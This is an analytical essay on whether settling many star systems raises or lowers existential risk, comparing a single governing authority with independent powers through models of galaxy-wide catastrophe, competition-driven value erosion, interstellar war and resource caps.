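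A well-meaning power can start a catastrophe by mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider agents who all want the common good and can each take some action that affects everyone. If each agent relies on its own judgment, someone takes the action more often than is best, because only one agent has to overestimate the benefits. If a hundred powers each independently have a 1 per cent chance of mistaking a disastrous experiment for a good one, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 63 per cent.

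*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that sensible agents would not act on their first impressions. It applies a 1998 result by Feddersen and Pesendorfer. To a power that cares only about the outcome, its decision to run the experiment matters only if no other power would run it. In that case, all the others have judged the experiment unwise, which is strong evidence against it. Each power should therefore demand better evidence as the number of powers grows, so p would fall as N rose.

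That reasoning protects only against honest mistakes among powers with the same aims. It would not restrain a power that wanted to cause the catastrophe, and JordanStone thinks the most likely motive is a wish to end astronomical suffering.

### Ord's model of planets

Ord combined the protective and the dangerous effects in one model. Each century, every planet has a 10 per cent chance of destroying its own civilisation and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying civilisation on all planets. All these chances are independent. Unless every planet fails in the same century, the survivors restore the others. The risk to the whole civilisation is

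1 − (1 − 0.1<sup>N</sup>) × (1 − 0.000001)<sup>N</sup>.

| Planets | Every planet fails locally | At least one planet destroys all | Total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 in a million | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2 in a million | 1% |
| 6 | 1 in a million | 6 in a million | 7.0 in a million |
| 7 | 0.1 in a million | 7 in a million | 7.1 in a million |
| 10,000 | effectively zero | 1% | 1% |
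| 1 million | effectively zero | 63% | 63% |

Total risk is lowest with six planets. Adding a sixth planet cuts the chance of simultaneous local failure from ten in a million to one in a million, and adds one in a million of new danger. Adding a seventh reduces that chance by only 0.9 in a million and adds another one in a million of new danger.

In this model, a civilisation can grow very large before it becomes less safe than a single planet, although JordanStone's title says that interstellar travel will "probably doom" the long-term future. Ten thousand planets are about as safe as two. The total risk returns to 10 per cent per century only at about 105,000 planets.

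Ord calls the model overly simple and its numbers arbitrary. The safest number of planets is not very sensitive to the galaxy-wide rate. If that rate were a thousand times lower, at one in a billion, the safest number would rise only from six to nine. The local rate matters more. If instead each planet had a 50 per cent chance of destroying itself, the safest number would be 19.

Other assumptions matter more than either rate. The risk keeps rising because each planet has the same chance of destroying all the others, however many there are, and nobody can defend against it. If only a power with the output of a thousand stars could start the catastrophe, small settlements would add nothing to the danger. The risk falls so quickly at first because local failures are independent. If a shared flaw, perhaps in software, had a 0.1 per cent chance per century of ruining every planet at once, adding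 planets could not bring the risk below that level, which is more than a hundred times the minimum in Ord's model.

### What changes when one authority decides

A single authority makes the settlements' choices depend on one another. Suppose all N settlements do whatever it decides, and its chance p of choosing disaster is the same as an independent power's. For a catastrophe that any one settlement could inflict on everyone, the chance that somebody chooses it falls from 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup> to p. But the chance that all the settlements ruin themselves rises from p<sup>N</sup> to p, because the same bad decision applies everywhere. With ten thousand settlements and p = 0.001, the chance that somebody inflicts a catastrophe on everyone falls from over 99.99 per cent to 0.1 per cent, while the chance that all the settlements ruin themselves rises from one in 10<sup>30,000</sup> to 0.1 per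 cent.

When a shared flaw makes many parts fail at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. A single authority makes such failures possible, but it removes the danger that one of ten thousand settlements will act alone. If no settlement could destroy the others, removing that danger would gain nothing.

Between these extremes, k independent blocs could each decide for their own settlements. The probability of losing at least one bloc would be 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> and the probability of losing them all would be p<sup>k</sup>, no matter how many settlements there are. If Ord's rates described the decisions of governments, each government would have a 10 per cent chance per century of ruining its own territory and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone. The risk of total ruin would then be 10 per cent with one government ruling ten thousand settlements, 1 per cent with ten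 thousand separate governments, and seven in a million with six governments. This overstates the advantage of six blocs, since governments that trade, copy one another or fight would not fail independently.

JordanStone (2026), in *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, also expects the safest number to be somewhere in the middle. If all the settlements are closely linked, one dangerous idea or one virus in shared infrastructure could cripple them all, but if there are too many independent ones, somebody will eventually cause a catastrophe. JordanStone suggests that advanced civilisations might converge on the same moral views, in which case few would risk destroying everyone, though they would only need to agree on not taking that risk. Such agreement would lower p without any authority, but settlements that reasoned alike could also make the same mistake.

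### Weakest links and best shots

Economists draw a similar distinction for public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared ways in which individual contributions can combine. Under a weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the amount everyone enjoys, as when a city wall is only as good as its lowest section. Under a best-shot rule, the largest contribution sets it. Preventing galaxy-wide catastrophes is close to a weakest-link problem, because one careless power can cause a catastrophe however careful the others are. Surviving local disasters is a best-shot problem, because one surviving settlement is enough to restore the rest.

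Hirshleifer's result is somewhat encouraging for independent powers. People tend to contribute too little when contributions add up. This tendency is weaker for weakest-link goods, because anyone who neglects one loses the benefit too, and stronger for best-shot goods, because everyone can wait for somebody else to provide them. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the same pattern in experiments with volunteers.

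The outlook is worse if the powers differ from one another. The economist Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies Hirshleifer's cases to the chance that a system fails. It shows that the reliability of a weakest-link system is determined by the participant who has the least to gain from reliability relative to the burden of providing it. A larger group is more likely to include someone for whom that burden is very high, so reliability falls as the group grows. If all the participants are identical, adding more makes no difference.

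Suppose, for example, that x units of care give a system reliability of 1 − e<sup>−x</sup>, and that each of a hundred powers values success at 1. In Varian's model, each power adds care until the next unit costs more than it gains. If a unit costs 0.01 for 99 of the powers and 0.2 for the last, the last power stops at a reliability of 80 per cent, and the rest have no reason to take more care than it does. The best level for the group depends on the average cost, 0.0119, and gives a reliability of 98.8 per cent. An authority that could impose this level on everyone would cut the chance of failure from 20 per cent to 1.2 per cent. Varian's remedy is a rule that makes careless parties pay for the damage after a failure, but that could not work if nobody survived.

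Under the cumulative formula, each power adds its own chance of disaster, so the group is less safe than its most careless member would be alone. In this respect, galaxy-wide risk is worse than a pure weakest-link problem, in which Hirshleifer's rule implies that a thousand equally careful powers are as safe as one.

### Choice and accident

So far p has covered both deliberate choices and accidents, but an authority would affect them differently. Let c be the chance per century that an independent power chooses to do something catastrophic, and let a be the chance that a site causes the catastrophe by accident while following every rule. With N independent powers, each running one site, the total risk is

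1 − (1 − c)<sup>N</sup>(1 − a)<sup>N</sup>.

If one authority makes all the choices and has the same chance c of choosing badly, the total risk is

1 − (1 − c)(1 − a)<sup>N</sup>.

The authority removes the exponent from the first factor only. With ten thousand sites, c = 0.001 and a = 0.000001, the total risk per century falls from over 99.99 per cent to about 1.1 per cent, most of it from accidents. With a million sites, the total risk under the authority is 63 per cent, even though a harmful choice remains unlikely.

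Ord made this point in his comment on JordanStone's essay. He had long thought that humanity would want to bind its settlements to a common constitution that banned hostile acts, advanced weapons and improper seizures of territory. He had not noticed that the risk of some accidents would still multiply with the number of worlds, even if all were coordinated and well-intentioned. He thinks humanity could perhaps bring its total risk down to 1 per cent per century within a few centuries. With 100 billion settled worlds, however, each would have to meet a standard 100 billion times stricter, or 0.00000000001 per cent per century. Ord adds that only the objective chance has to be this low, so people could permit an activity without being 99.999999999 per cent sure they had judged it correctly.

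Ord doubts that population affects the risk of vacuum decay in the same way as the number of star systems. He thinks a well-governed system can guard against its most irresponsible citizens, but a single irresponsible or unlucky system could endanger the whole galaxy. Doubling the number of independently governed systems might therefore double the overall risk, while doubling one system's population would not double the chance that it triggers vacuum decay. JordanStone counts both individuals and civilisations as possible causes of a catastrophe. Ord's view is more convincing if triggering vacuum decay takes a star's whole energy output, since no private citizen could gather that unnoticed. If a small laboratory were enough, a government would have to watch everyone in its system, and a larger population would again mean more risk.

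The risk of accidents depends on the number of sites where one could happen. An authority that allowed a dangerous experiment at three sites instead of ten thousand would reduce accidental risk too, but only by restricting what settlements may do, which goes beyond coordinating them.

### How dangerous the authority may be

The authority could also fail in ways that have nothing to do with the catastrophes it exists to prevent. Let A be the chance per century that it ruins the future through any fault of its own, and suppose that it stops every settlement from choosing a galaxy-wide catastrophe. If accidents are equally common with and without the authority, the accident terms cancel, and the authority is safer as long as

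A < 1 − (1 − c)<sup>N</sup>.

The right-hand side is the cumulative formula with c in place of p, so the earlier table also gives the break-even values. With a thousand powers that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of choosing disaster, a single authority would be safer even if its own chance of ruin were 60 per cent per century. With ten thousand powers and a chance of one in a million each, the authority's risk must stay below 1 per cent. For the same number of powers with a chance of one in a billion each, the limit is 0.001 per cent. The argument for a single authority therefore depends heavily on c, which nobody can measure. Estimates of c that differ by a factor of a thousand can lead to opposite conclusions.

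An authority might also miss some attempts. If it prevents a fraction s of them, the condition becomes approximately

A < 1 − e<sup>−sNc</sup>.

For ten thousand powers with c at one in a million, stopping 90 per cent of attempts lowers the limit from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. With c at one in a thousand, an authority that stopped 90 per cent of attempts would be safer than ten thousand independent powers under almost any assumption about its own faults, but the civilisation would still have a 63 per cent chance of destruction every century.

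These comparisons count every kind of ruin as equally bad. Someone who thinks a permanent tyranny worse than extinction would demand a lower A.

### Risks that recur for millions of years

A risk that is small over a century can be fatal over the lifetime of a galaxy. If N powers each face a constant chance p of catastrophe per century for T centuries, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>NT</sup>. Ten thousand powers have a 99 per cent chance of surviving a million years only if p is below about one in ten billion. For a billion years, the limit is about one in ten trillion.

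A civilisation can last for ever only if its combined risk per century falls fast enough for the sum over all future centuries to stay finite. Ord suggests reducing the risk by a constant fraction each century. If it started at 1 per cent and halved every century, the sum would be 2 per cent, and the civilisation would have about a 98 per cent chance of surviving for ever. If the number of powers doubled every century, each power's risk would have to fall to a quarter of its previous level every century to keep the combined risk halving. Ord regards this as a huge challenge for a civilisation that adds billions of places within a few centuries. A slower decline can also be enough. A risk of 1 per cent divided by the square of the number of centuries elapsed adds up to 1.6 per cent, but a risk of 1 per cent divided by the number of centuries adds up without limit.

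A single authority faces the same requirement. If its chance of ruin stayed at 0.1 per cent per century, Thorstad's formula would give it an expected future of 999 centuries, about as long as light takes to cross the Milky Way. Rendall argues in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a second reply to Thorstad, that a benign superintelligent singleton might permanently neutralise the other existential risks. He thinks one could reasonably give a 5 or 10 per cent probability that a singleton, space settlement or some unforeseen development will secure humanity's long-term survival.

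Some of the authority's risk may come at its founding. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the founding goes ruinously wrong and no risk afterwards, while ten thousand independent powers would together run a 1 per cent risk every century. The independent powers are safer over periods shorter than about 22 centuries, and the authority is safer over longer ones. If the authority also carried a risk of 0.5 per cent per century after its founding, it would be safer only over periods longer than about 45 centuries, and if that risk were 1 per cent or more, it would never be safer.

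Galaxy-wide catastrophes may not be physically possible. JordanStone puts the probability that they are at 20 to 70 per cent. The total risk of such catastrophes from independent powers cannot exceed that probability, however long the future lasts. Even if independent powers were certain to cause any catastrophe that was possible, and a single authority were certain to prevent it, the authority would reduce the total risk only if its own chance of ruin, over its whole existence, were below that probability.

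## Competition and war between independent powers

A second argument for a single authority is that it could prevent harmful competition and war between independent powers. These could do lasting damage without a galaxy-wide catastrophe. Every power might survive but lose what made survival worthwhile, because those that cared only about growth would outcompete the rest. Writers call this permanent loss of what people care about value erosion. Independent powers might also go to war out of greed or fear, even if no weapon could destroy them all.

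### How competition could remove what people value

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways value erosion might happen. In the first, people copy their minds into computers, and engineers learn to split these copies, called uploads, into modules for tasks such as arithmetic, language and decision-making. An upload that hires the best module for each task earns more than one that does everything itself, so uploads that keep a complete mind lose ground until none remain. The result could be a rich and intricate economy in which nothing is conscious, so nobody benefits from the wealth. In the second, the workers stay conscious, but constant drudgery pays better than friendship, art or play, and these disappear.

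The argument for a singleton rests on five premises:

1. Future beings will differ in how much they spend on anything other than multiplying and gathering resources.
2. They will pass these tendencies on to their copies or descendants.
3. Resources will run short, so some beings can multiply only at the expense of others.
4. The lives that people value are not the most productive ones.
5. No power smaller than a singleton can protect those lives from competition.

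The first two premises are easy to accept, since some people alive today would want to make many copies of themselves. Bostrom supports the third by explaining why most people now live well above subsistence. The economy has grown faster than the population, because few people want as many children as possible and children take years to mature. Neither limit would apply to uploads. If they doubled in number every week, one upload would become more than 100 billion in 37 weeks. Settling space could not keep up with that growth, because even expansion at the speed of light adds territory at a rate that grows only with the square of the time elapsed.

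The fourth premise is the least certain. Human-like minds might be efficient if modules work well only with others made to fit them. Art and humour might also survive as signals of hidden qualities, just as a peacock's tail shows that its owner is fit enough to carry it. Bostrom doubts that signalling would save them. Much display in nature serves sexual selection, but uploads would reproduce by copying. Auditors might also inspect an upload's qualities directly instead of relying on signals. And some costly signals are worthless in themselves, such as the public destruction of wealth by rival Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest. These points show that valued activities might not survive. That is enough for Bostrom's argument, because he claims only that there is no strong reason to accept or reject the assumption that competition works against them.

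The case for a singleton depends on the fifth premise. One way to protect valued lives would be to prevent ruthless competitors from arising. Error-correcting codes could stop copying mistakes, but learning, enhancement and new combinations of modules could still change what a being wants. Bostrom therefore prefers to change the rewards, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising complete minds. He doubts that a free market would do this on its own. Ruthless agents might rob the others or capture their governments, and later generations might lose their ancestors' preferences. Even if everyone wanted conscious life to continue, each might leave others to pay for it.

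A local power could adopt these taxes, but it would then produce less than rivals that did not. It would have limited competition among its own members but would still have to compete with its neighbours. It might even abandon its subsidies early because it expected to lose. A singleton has no outside rivals, so its generosity would not put it at a competitive disadvantage.

Small differences in growth could matter over long periods. Suppose two powers start with equal wealth, and one reinvests everything and grows by 2 per cent a year, while the other spends a little on art and grows by 1.8 per cent. After a thousand years, the second holds about 12 per cent of their combined wealth, and after five thousand years less than 0.01 per cent. Although the second power is still far richer than when it began, Bostrom counts this as a disaster because the first uses up resources that could have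 supported better lives.

But neither power could grow like that for five thousand years. Growth of 2 per cent a year multiplies wealth by 100 billion in less than 1,300 years, far less than the time light takes to cross the Milky Way. Once a power has fully developed its territory, its rivals can increase their share only by conquering that territory or by reaching unclaimed stars first. The fifth premise is therefore too strong. A well-defended local power could remain inefficient for ever without losing its territory, although its rivals might reach the unclaimed stars first.

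### A race for unclaimed space

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models that race. Colonists send out "seeds", ships that each try to found a colony at an "oasis" such as a star. The first seed to arrive keeps the oasis, since it is hard to see how anyone could enforce property rights against ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. The new colony grows for a while and then launches seeds of its own. The number of daughter colonies it can expect is

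G = R / (C × A),

where R is the resources it has gathered, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. If a colony grows for s years before launching, and its seeds travel a distance x at speed v, its line of descendants advances at an average speed of

x / (s + x/v).

A colony that waits longer before launching seeds has more resources and more daughters, but its descendants advance more slowly. Suppose that oases are 10 light-years apart, seeds travel at half the speed of light, and one seed in a hundred survives. A colony that waits 500 years can launch 1,000 seeds and expect ten daughters, while one that waits 300 years can launch only 100 seeds and expect one. But the slower lineage takes 520,000 years to cross 10,000 light-years and the faster one takes 320,000, so the slower settlers find every oasis on the route already occupied.

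Hanson proves that at the leading edge G, the number of surviving daughters per colony, must equal one. If colonies had two surviving daughters each, some could leave earlier or fly further and still replace themselves, and their descendants would pull ahead. Almost everything a frontier colony produces therefore goes into seeds that never arrive. Colonies also face extreme pressure to make their seeds tougher. When seeds face a constant danger per light-year, making them twice as tough reduces A, the number launched per survivor, to its square root. If a trillion ordinary seeds would yield one survivor, so would a million that were twice as tough, and a frontier colony would devote up to a million times as many resources to each of them.

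This process requires only that colonists differ, colonies act independently, and the race lasts long enough for the fastest to lead it. No one has to value speed at the start. Most of the settled volume will eventually lie far behind the frontier, but Hanson expects colonists there to keep the preferences of the ancestors who won the race. They would hurry after the frontier instead of building lasting civilisations.

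Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. The fast settlers use whatever supports rapid growth. They may ignore most starlight and most of the mass of stars, because large engineering projects take too long to return the resources put into them, and they never colonise some oases. The paper's title therefore overstates the loss. Slower settlers with other values could follow and use what remained, and a second wave at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed would cover about half the volume. Hanson admits that he has not analysed such waves carefully. He also leaves out changes in technology and the possibility that colonies would coordinate.

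Selection for speed also depends on the distance between stops. *Space races*, a study of how fast a civilisation could settle the universe, points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection acts over many generations. Ships that flew straight to distant galaxies would pass through only a few generations, so the fastest variants would have much less opportunity to take over.

In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argues that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. In an earlier mailing list message, Hanson (2003) made the stronger claim that nobody could take control of evolution in the long run without unified control over the universe. His model supports a narrower conclusion. The waste comes from letting the first arrival keep each star, so an agreement to divide up the stars before departure would remove much of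 the waste if settlers obeyed it. The agreement would not have to govern anything else.

### Whether anything less than a singleton would be enough

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls the general danger an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming is an example. Early farmers were less healthy and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farmland supported more people, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming.

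Assadi argues that such an outcome is hard to avoid without at least one of three conditions. The first is a world government that also governs any settlements in space and could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that nobody wants. It would have to last, because a government that broke up after a million years would leave most of the future to competition.

Strong multilateral coordination is the second condition. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey prevented overfishing by limiting licences, drawing lots for numbered spots and moving one spot along each day. They policed one another without an outside authority. Powers in different star systems could not watch each other as easily, but they might jointly build machines to enforce a treaty. Each side would have to trust the other's engineering. Assadi describes a 2015 contest to hide malicious code in software for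 inspecting nuclear weapons. The winning program could pass an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead.

The third condition is a strong defensive advantage, a state of technology in which holding territory requires far fewer resources than seizing or destroying it. Some hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life without needing to agree with farmers about anything, because farmers long had no ships that could reach them.

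If an evolutionary future is inevitable without all three conditions, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Assadi gives no numbers. Factors of 70, 70 and 50 per cent would give a lower bound of 24.5 per cent. A 10 per cent chance that extinction or uncontrolled AI came first would reduce this to about 22 per cent. To bring the bound below 1 per cent with three equal factors, one would have to be more than 78 per cent confident that each condition would hold, even assuming that the earlier ones had failed. Few people could justify that much confidence about the distant future.

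The last factor deserves the most attention in space, because defenders may have a large advantage over interstellar distances. In the example, lowering this factor from 50 to 20 per cent reduces the bound from 24.5 to 9.8 per cent. The bound measures only whether somebody chose the future. An unchosen future could still be a good one, since competition produced much of what people now enjoy. Defence also protects only what a power already holds, so it would not stop a wasteful race for unclaimed stars.

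Assadi does not recommend a world government on these grounds. If competition shapes history more than decisions do, decisions may do little to prevent value erosion. A world government would also increase the risk of a global tyranny, which might be much more stable than any local one. Promoting multilateral coordination may be more promising. Bostrom gives a similar warning about a singleton.

### Spreading first and pursuing values later

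The main reply to Bostrom and Hanson is that a power can compete without giving up its values. Assadi traces this reply to the researcher Carl Shulman in 2012 and says that another researcher, Paul Christiano, developed it in 2013.

Shulman imagines two civilisations that start expanding at the same time, one that wants to create happy lives and another that wants only to expand. He argues that the first can copy the second's strategy, sending probes at nearly the maximum speed and creating happy lives only after the race is over. The extra instructions its probes would need would be tiny compared with the engines, fuel and technical knowledge that every probe must carry. If the instructions slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, it would fall only a hundredth of a light-year behind over 10 billion light-years. Because cosmic expansion limits how far any probe can travel, the faster probes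 could never turn such a small lead into a large one. An even division of the reachable universe would then give the first civilisation about half of what it could have had alone.

This also answers part of Bostrom's first scenario, because a probe does not need to be conscious to carry instructions for creating conscious beings later. Outsourcing work to mindless modules is a disaster only if no one keeps control over the purpose of that work.

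Christiano adds that selection should favour patience over selfishness. Someone who wants a happy universe in a million years has as much reason to gather resources now as someone who wants a universe full of copies of themselves. Animals rarely plan this far ahead, and parents cannot pass their values on exactly, which may be why evolution has favoured drives such as hunger and lust instead. Machines that planned for the long term and copied their goals accurately would have neither limitation. People who care only about the near future would gradually lose influence to people who care about the distant future.

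The reply requires values to survive the race unchanged. Digital copies can be almost perfect, but Bostrom's point about learning and enhancement applies to probes that must solve new problems for billions of years. A probe might also decide at each stop that it still needs to race. The reply also requires settlers to be able to defend what they have won, because a civilisation that turns to making happy lives has fewer resources for weapons than one that doesn't. If attackers have the advantage, a civilisation can never safely make that change. Even when the reply succeeds, everyone at the frontier still uses up resources for speed, so an agreement not to race would leave more for all of them.

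Patience also says nothing about whether the patient have good values. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, objects that religious and political fanatics care about the distant future too. He models groups with the replicator equation, under which a group's share of the population rises whenever it spreads faster than the average:

dx/dt = x × (f − f̄),

where x is the group's share, f is the rate at which it spreads and f̄ is the average rate for the whole population.

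In one of Crawford's examples, people who care about the future and have values like Christiano's start at 1 per cent of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5. Fanatics start at 0.2 per cent and spread at 1.8, while everyone else spreads at 1. The first group grows to about 20 per cent after eight time steps, then shrinks to about 1 per cent by the twentieth as the fanatics take over. Crawford concedes that no group is likely to keep such a growth advantage for ever, and uses the model only to show that patience alone does not guarantee a good result. Cooperative people may gain influence over fanatics, or fanatics may seize it by ignoring rules that others respect. He thinks nobody can assign a principled probability to either possibility.

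Shulman and Christiano weaken the claim that competition must destroy what people value, but they do not show that values with no competitive disadvantage will be good. A single authority would face the same problem, since patient and ruthless people might also be the most likely to control it.

### Whether distant settlements would fight

The argument that independent powers would go to war starts with their fear of one another. In *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018), Phil Torres, who writes about existential risk, argues that settlers on different worlds would become different species, partly through natural selection but mostly by modifying their bodies and brains. Their languages, religions and governments would diverge too. They would struggle to understand one another's intentions, and some might doubt that the others were conscious.

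Such distrust can produce what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which two settlements may go to war even though both want peace. One settlement builds defences in case its neighbour attacks. The neighbour cannot tell whether these are preparations for an attack, so it arms too, which seems to confirm the first settlement's suspicions.

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes proposed that people escape fear of one another by accepting a ruler, or Leviathan, strong enough to keep order. Torres thinks distance rules this out, because police would arrive decades too late to stop a conflict. Deterrence would fail too, because a victim with billions of possible enemies might not know whom to punish. A settlement might then strike first merely because a neighbour could become dangerous later.

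Torres drew on the work of the political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose book *Dark Skies* appeared in 2020. According to Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?*, Deudney expects space to have no higher authority to settle disputes and attack to be much easier there than defence. A 2023 review of the book, also titled *Dark Skies*, adds that he expects humanity to split into many species, which may make new kinds of biological warfare possible. The Space Review objects that Deudney never compares the threats he describes with and without space settlements. The omission matters because armed rivals confined to one planet can also destroy one another.

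*Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), an essay on Torres's argument, reduces it to two premises: peace between the stars requires an interstellar Leviathan, and nobody can build one. It follows only that war would be possible, not likely. The essay also doubts the first premise. Hobbes's trap arises when people compete for the same resources and can threaten one another, whereas settlements 200 light-years apart might have nothing to fight over and no reason to care what the others did. Torres answers the related suggestion that trade or democracy might keep the peace by pointing out that nothing guarantees either among distant species.

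Ćirković's reply to Torres, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, adds that war is a poor way to gain resources. An expedition would be slow and expensive, and defenders facing defeat could destroy what the attackers came to take. Billions of undefended stars would be easier targets. Fanatics who wanted converts could broadcast their message instead of sending an army. Rulers might be unable to govern across delays of millennia, but delays of years or decades resemble those that ancient empires coped with.

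Ćirković also expects the urge to fight to fade once beings no longer reproduce biologically, because aggression and tribal loyalty are products of natural selection. This is his weakest argument, because selection needs only variation, copying and competition, and Hanson's seeds have all three without biology. Ćirković relies on selection elsewhere in the paper, when he says that a machine whose goal is to make spaceships would soon defeat one whose goal is to make paperclips, and would fill the universe with its own values. If so, selection for expansion continues after biological reproduction ends, and some of the motives for conflict may continue too.

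He is more persuasive about biological warfare. Pathogens that harm only one species are a small minority, and smallpox is the only one he names that shaped human history. But natural diseases are poor evidence of what an engineer could design against a rival species.

These replies weaken the fear of a first strike but do not remove it. Suppose a settlement expects to be destroyed if its strike fails. It gains by attacking only if the strike is more likely to succeed than the settlement is to survive without attacking. If it sees a 5 per cent chance that its neighbour will ever destroy it, a first strike must have more than a 95 per cent chance of success. A strong defensive advantage would make that almost impossible, even between settlements that hated each other. Torres's argument is strongest for settlements that are close enough to surprise one another and have most of their people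 on planets. Divergence adds to the danger between such settlements, but it would not lead to war if neither side had the means to win.

Torres concludes that humanity should delay settling space for as long as possible rather than build a single authority. That conclusion depends on the claim that distance makes a Leviathan impossible. If enforcers stationed in every star system in advance could keep the peace, the same fears would support a single authority instead of delay.

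Ćirković thinks either remedy could be worse than the danger. He argues that if diversity leads to war, the same reasoning would justify suppressing it on Earth, where new kinds of people and belief will also appear and enemies are much easier to reach. He blames history's worst atrocities on attempts to impose uniformity. In a footnote he says that much of this criticism could apply to Bostrom's singleton. A ban on settlement would carry the same risk of tyranny, because someone would need enough power to stop every group that wanted to leave.

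## Ways to stop any settlement from causing a galaxy-wide catastrophe

A ban on all settlement is only the most drastic way to keep settlements from destroying one another. *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* looks for milder ones. It blames the danger on actors that are powerful enough to start a galaxy-wide catastrophe, divergent enough to act independently and pursue different goals, and abundant, meaning spread over many places. JordanStone wants to remove at least one of these features while leaving most of the universe's resources available for good purposes, not raising the risk of astronomical suffering, and letting people choose their own goals. Eight arrangements have been the main candidates:

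| Arrangement | Feature it removes | Who holds power | What it bans | Who stops a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource cap with an enforcer | Power | The enforcer | Owning more than a set amount | The enforcer |
| Resource cap by agreement | Power | The settlements jointly | Owning more than a set amount | Other settlements |
| Monitors in every settlement | Power | The settlements, within limits | A list of dangerous activities | Whoever the monitors alert |
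| The same AI at every star | Divergence | The AI copies, or whoever updates them | Whatever the shared program rules out | The other copies |
| Machine outposts | Abundance | The home system | Independent actors anywhere else | The home system |
| Virtual worlds | Power and abundance | The machines that run them | Any influence on the world outside | The same machines |
| Low-technology settlements | Power | Their guardians | Advanced technology | The guardians |
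| No expansion | Abundance | Authorities at home | Leaving | The same authorities |

### Caps on resources

A cap would keep every settlement's resources below the minimum needed to start a galaxy-wide catastrophe. Only the enforcer could legally own more. Large breaches would be hard to hide because engineering on the scale of stars is relatively easy to see from far away (Lacki 2015, *SETI at Planck Energy*).

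JordanStone thinks this could work well but wonders how the enforcer should distribute its forces. Suppose ten thousand settlements own one star each and the enforcer owns a thousand. If it spreads its forces evenly, it has only a tenth of a star's output at each settlement, so it is weaker than every settlement it guards. If it keeps them together, they may be thousands of years away when a settlement breaks the rule. With equal technology, the enforcer could be stronger everywhere only by holding more than half of all the resources. One way to arrange this would be to give each settlement a tenth of its star's output and the enforcer the rest, which it could put to good use while nobody was breaking the rule.

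Settlements could also each stay under the cap but pool what they own. JordanStone suggests that to prevent this, the enforcer might have to oversee communications and approve joint projects, which would restrict freedom far more than a limit on property does. The enforcer might also abuse its power or start a catastrophe itself.

Nobody knows where to set the cap. Some of the physicists surveyed by Stone and colleagues suggested that vacuum decay might take an accelerator that reaches the Planck energy, at which quantum effects on gravity become strong. Lacki calculates the least energy such a machine would need to produce a single collision of interest. A proton collider would need the energy contained in about 70 times the mass of the Sun, because only about one collision in 10<sup>41</sup> would be useful. About 70,000 Suns would have to shine for the present age of the universe to supply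 that much. Neutrinos interact much less and so waste less energy, so a neutrino collider would need only a tenth of the energy in the Moon's mass, which the Sun emits in a few tens of thousands of years.

A cap of one star per settlement would therefore rule out the proton machine but not the neutrino machine, unless it also stopped settlements from saving up energy. If Strumia's calculation for the Higgs field is right, the energy needed is under a kilojoule and the difficulty is arranging the particles, so a cap on energy would not help. In proposing the cap, JordanStone simply assumes that threats needing few resources, such as self-replicating spacecraft and dangerous ideas, are harmless or unreal.

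Settlements might instead agree to keep the cap and join forces against any that exceeded it. Each would have a selfish reason to help, since a neighbour that grew too large might dominate them all. But JordanStone expects that, among billions of civilisations, a few would often decide that the limit was foolish and combine their resources. The defensive advantage that protects peaceful settlements would also protect these. If an attacker needed ten times the defender's resources, ten neighbours would have to commit all their resources to subdue one settlement that broke the agreement.

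Duncan Forgan's simulation in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (2016) illustrates how hard it is to spread a norm across the galaxy. It placed alien civilisations throughout the galaxy's habitable zone and gave each a random starting date and lifespan. A civilisation joined an older one's group only if the older one's signals could reach it before it developed its own customs. With lifespans of about 100,000 years, the civilisations usually formed at least three groups, even when more than a thousand arose at nearly the same time. A single group formed only if lifespans were much longer and starting dates were close together.

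Human settlements would have an advantage over these aliens, because they could all agree to the rule before leaving home. But Forgan also notes that a group may abandon a treaty it once respected as its membership and culture change, and a common origin does not prevent that.

### Settlements that lack the means or the motive

Sending the same AI system to every star would leave settlements powerful but make them behave in roughly the same way. JordanStone remarks that the probability of a galaxy-wide catastrophe would therefore be very close to 0 or 1. The designers might not know which until it was too late. One reader of JordanStone's earlier essay pointed out that settlements under the same governance could restore whatever one of them lost, though JordanStone doubted that anything could protect them from vacuum decay.

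The copies would also need to learn about new dangers. JordanStone suggests that a central authority could send them updates on physics and moral theory, but calls this centre a dangerous single point of failure. An update would take 50,000 years to reach a copy 50,000 light-years away, and the copy might meet the danger before the update arrived. A corrupted update would eventually reach every copy.

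Ord proposes making almost every settlement incapable of causing a galaxy-wide catastrophe. Some could have no inhabitants and only gather energy for a later project, or produce happiness directly if machines can feel it. Others could be pleasant societies with relatively little technology, or virtual worlds whose inhabitants had no power outside them. Population ethics addresses whether such lives would be as good as others. Each of these arrangements moves the power to cause a catastrophe to somebody outside the settlement.

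Somebody in the home system would control any machine outposts. If one government there commanded ten thousand outposts, it would control the output of ten thousand stars, far more than any independent settlement would have had. Fewer actors could start a catastrophe, but those that remained would be stronger.

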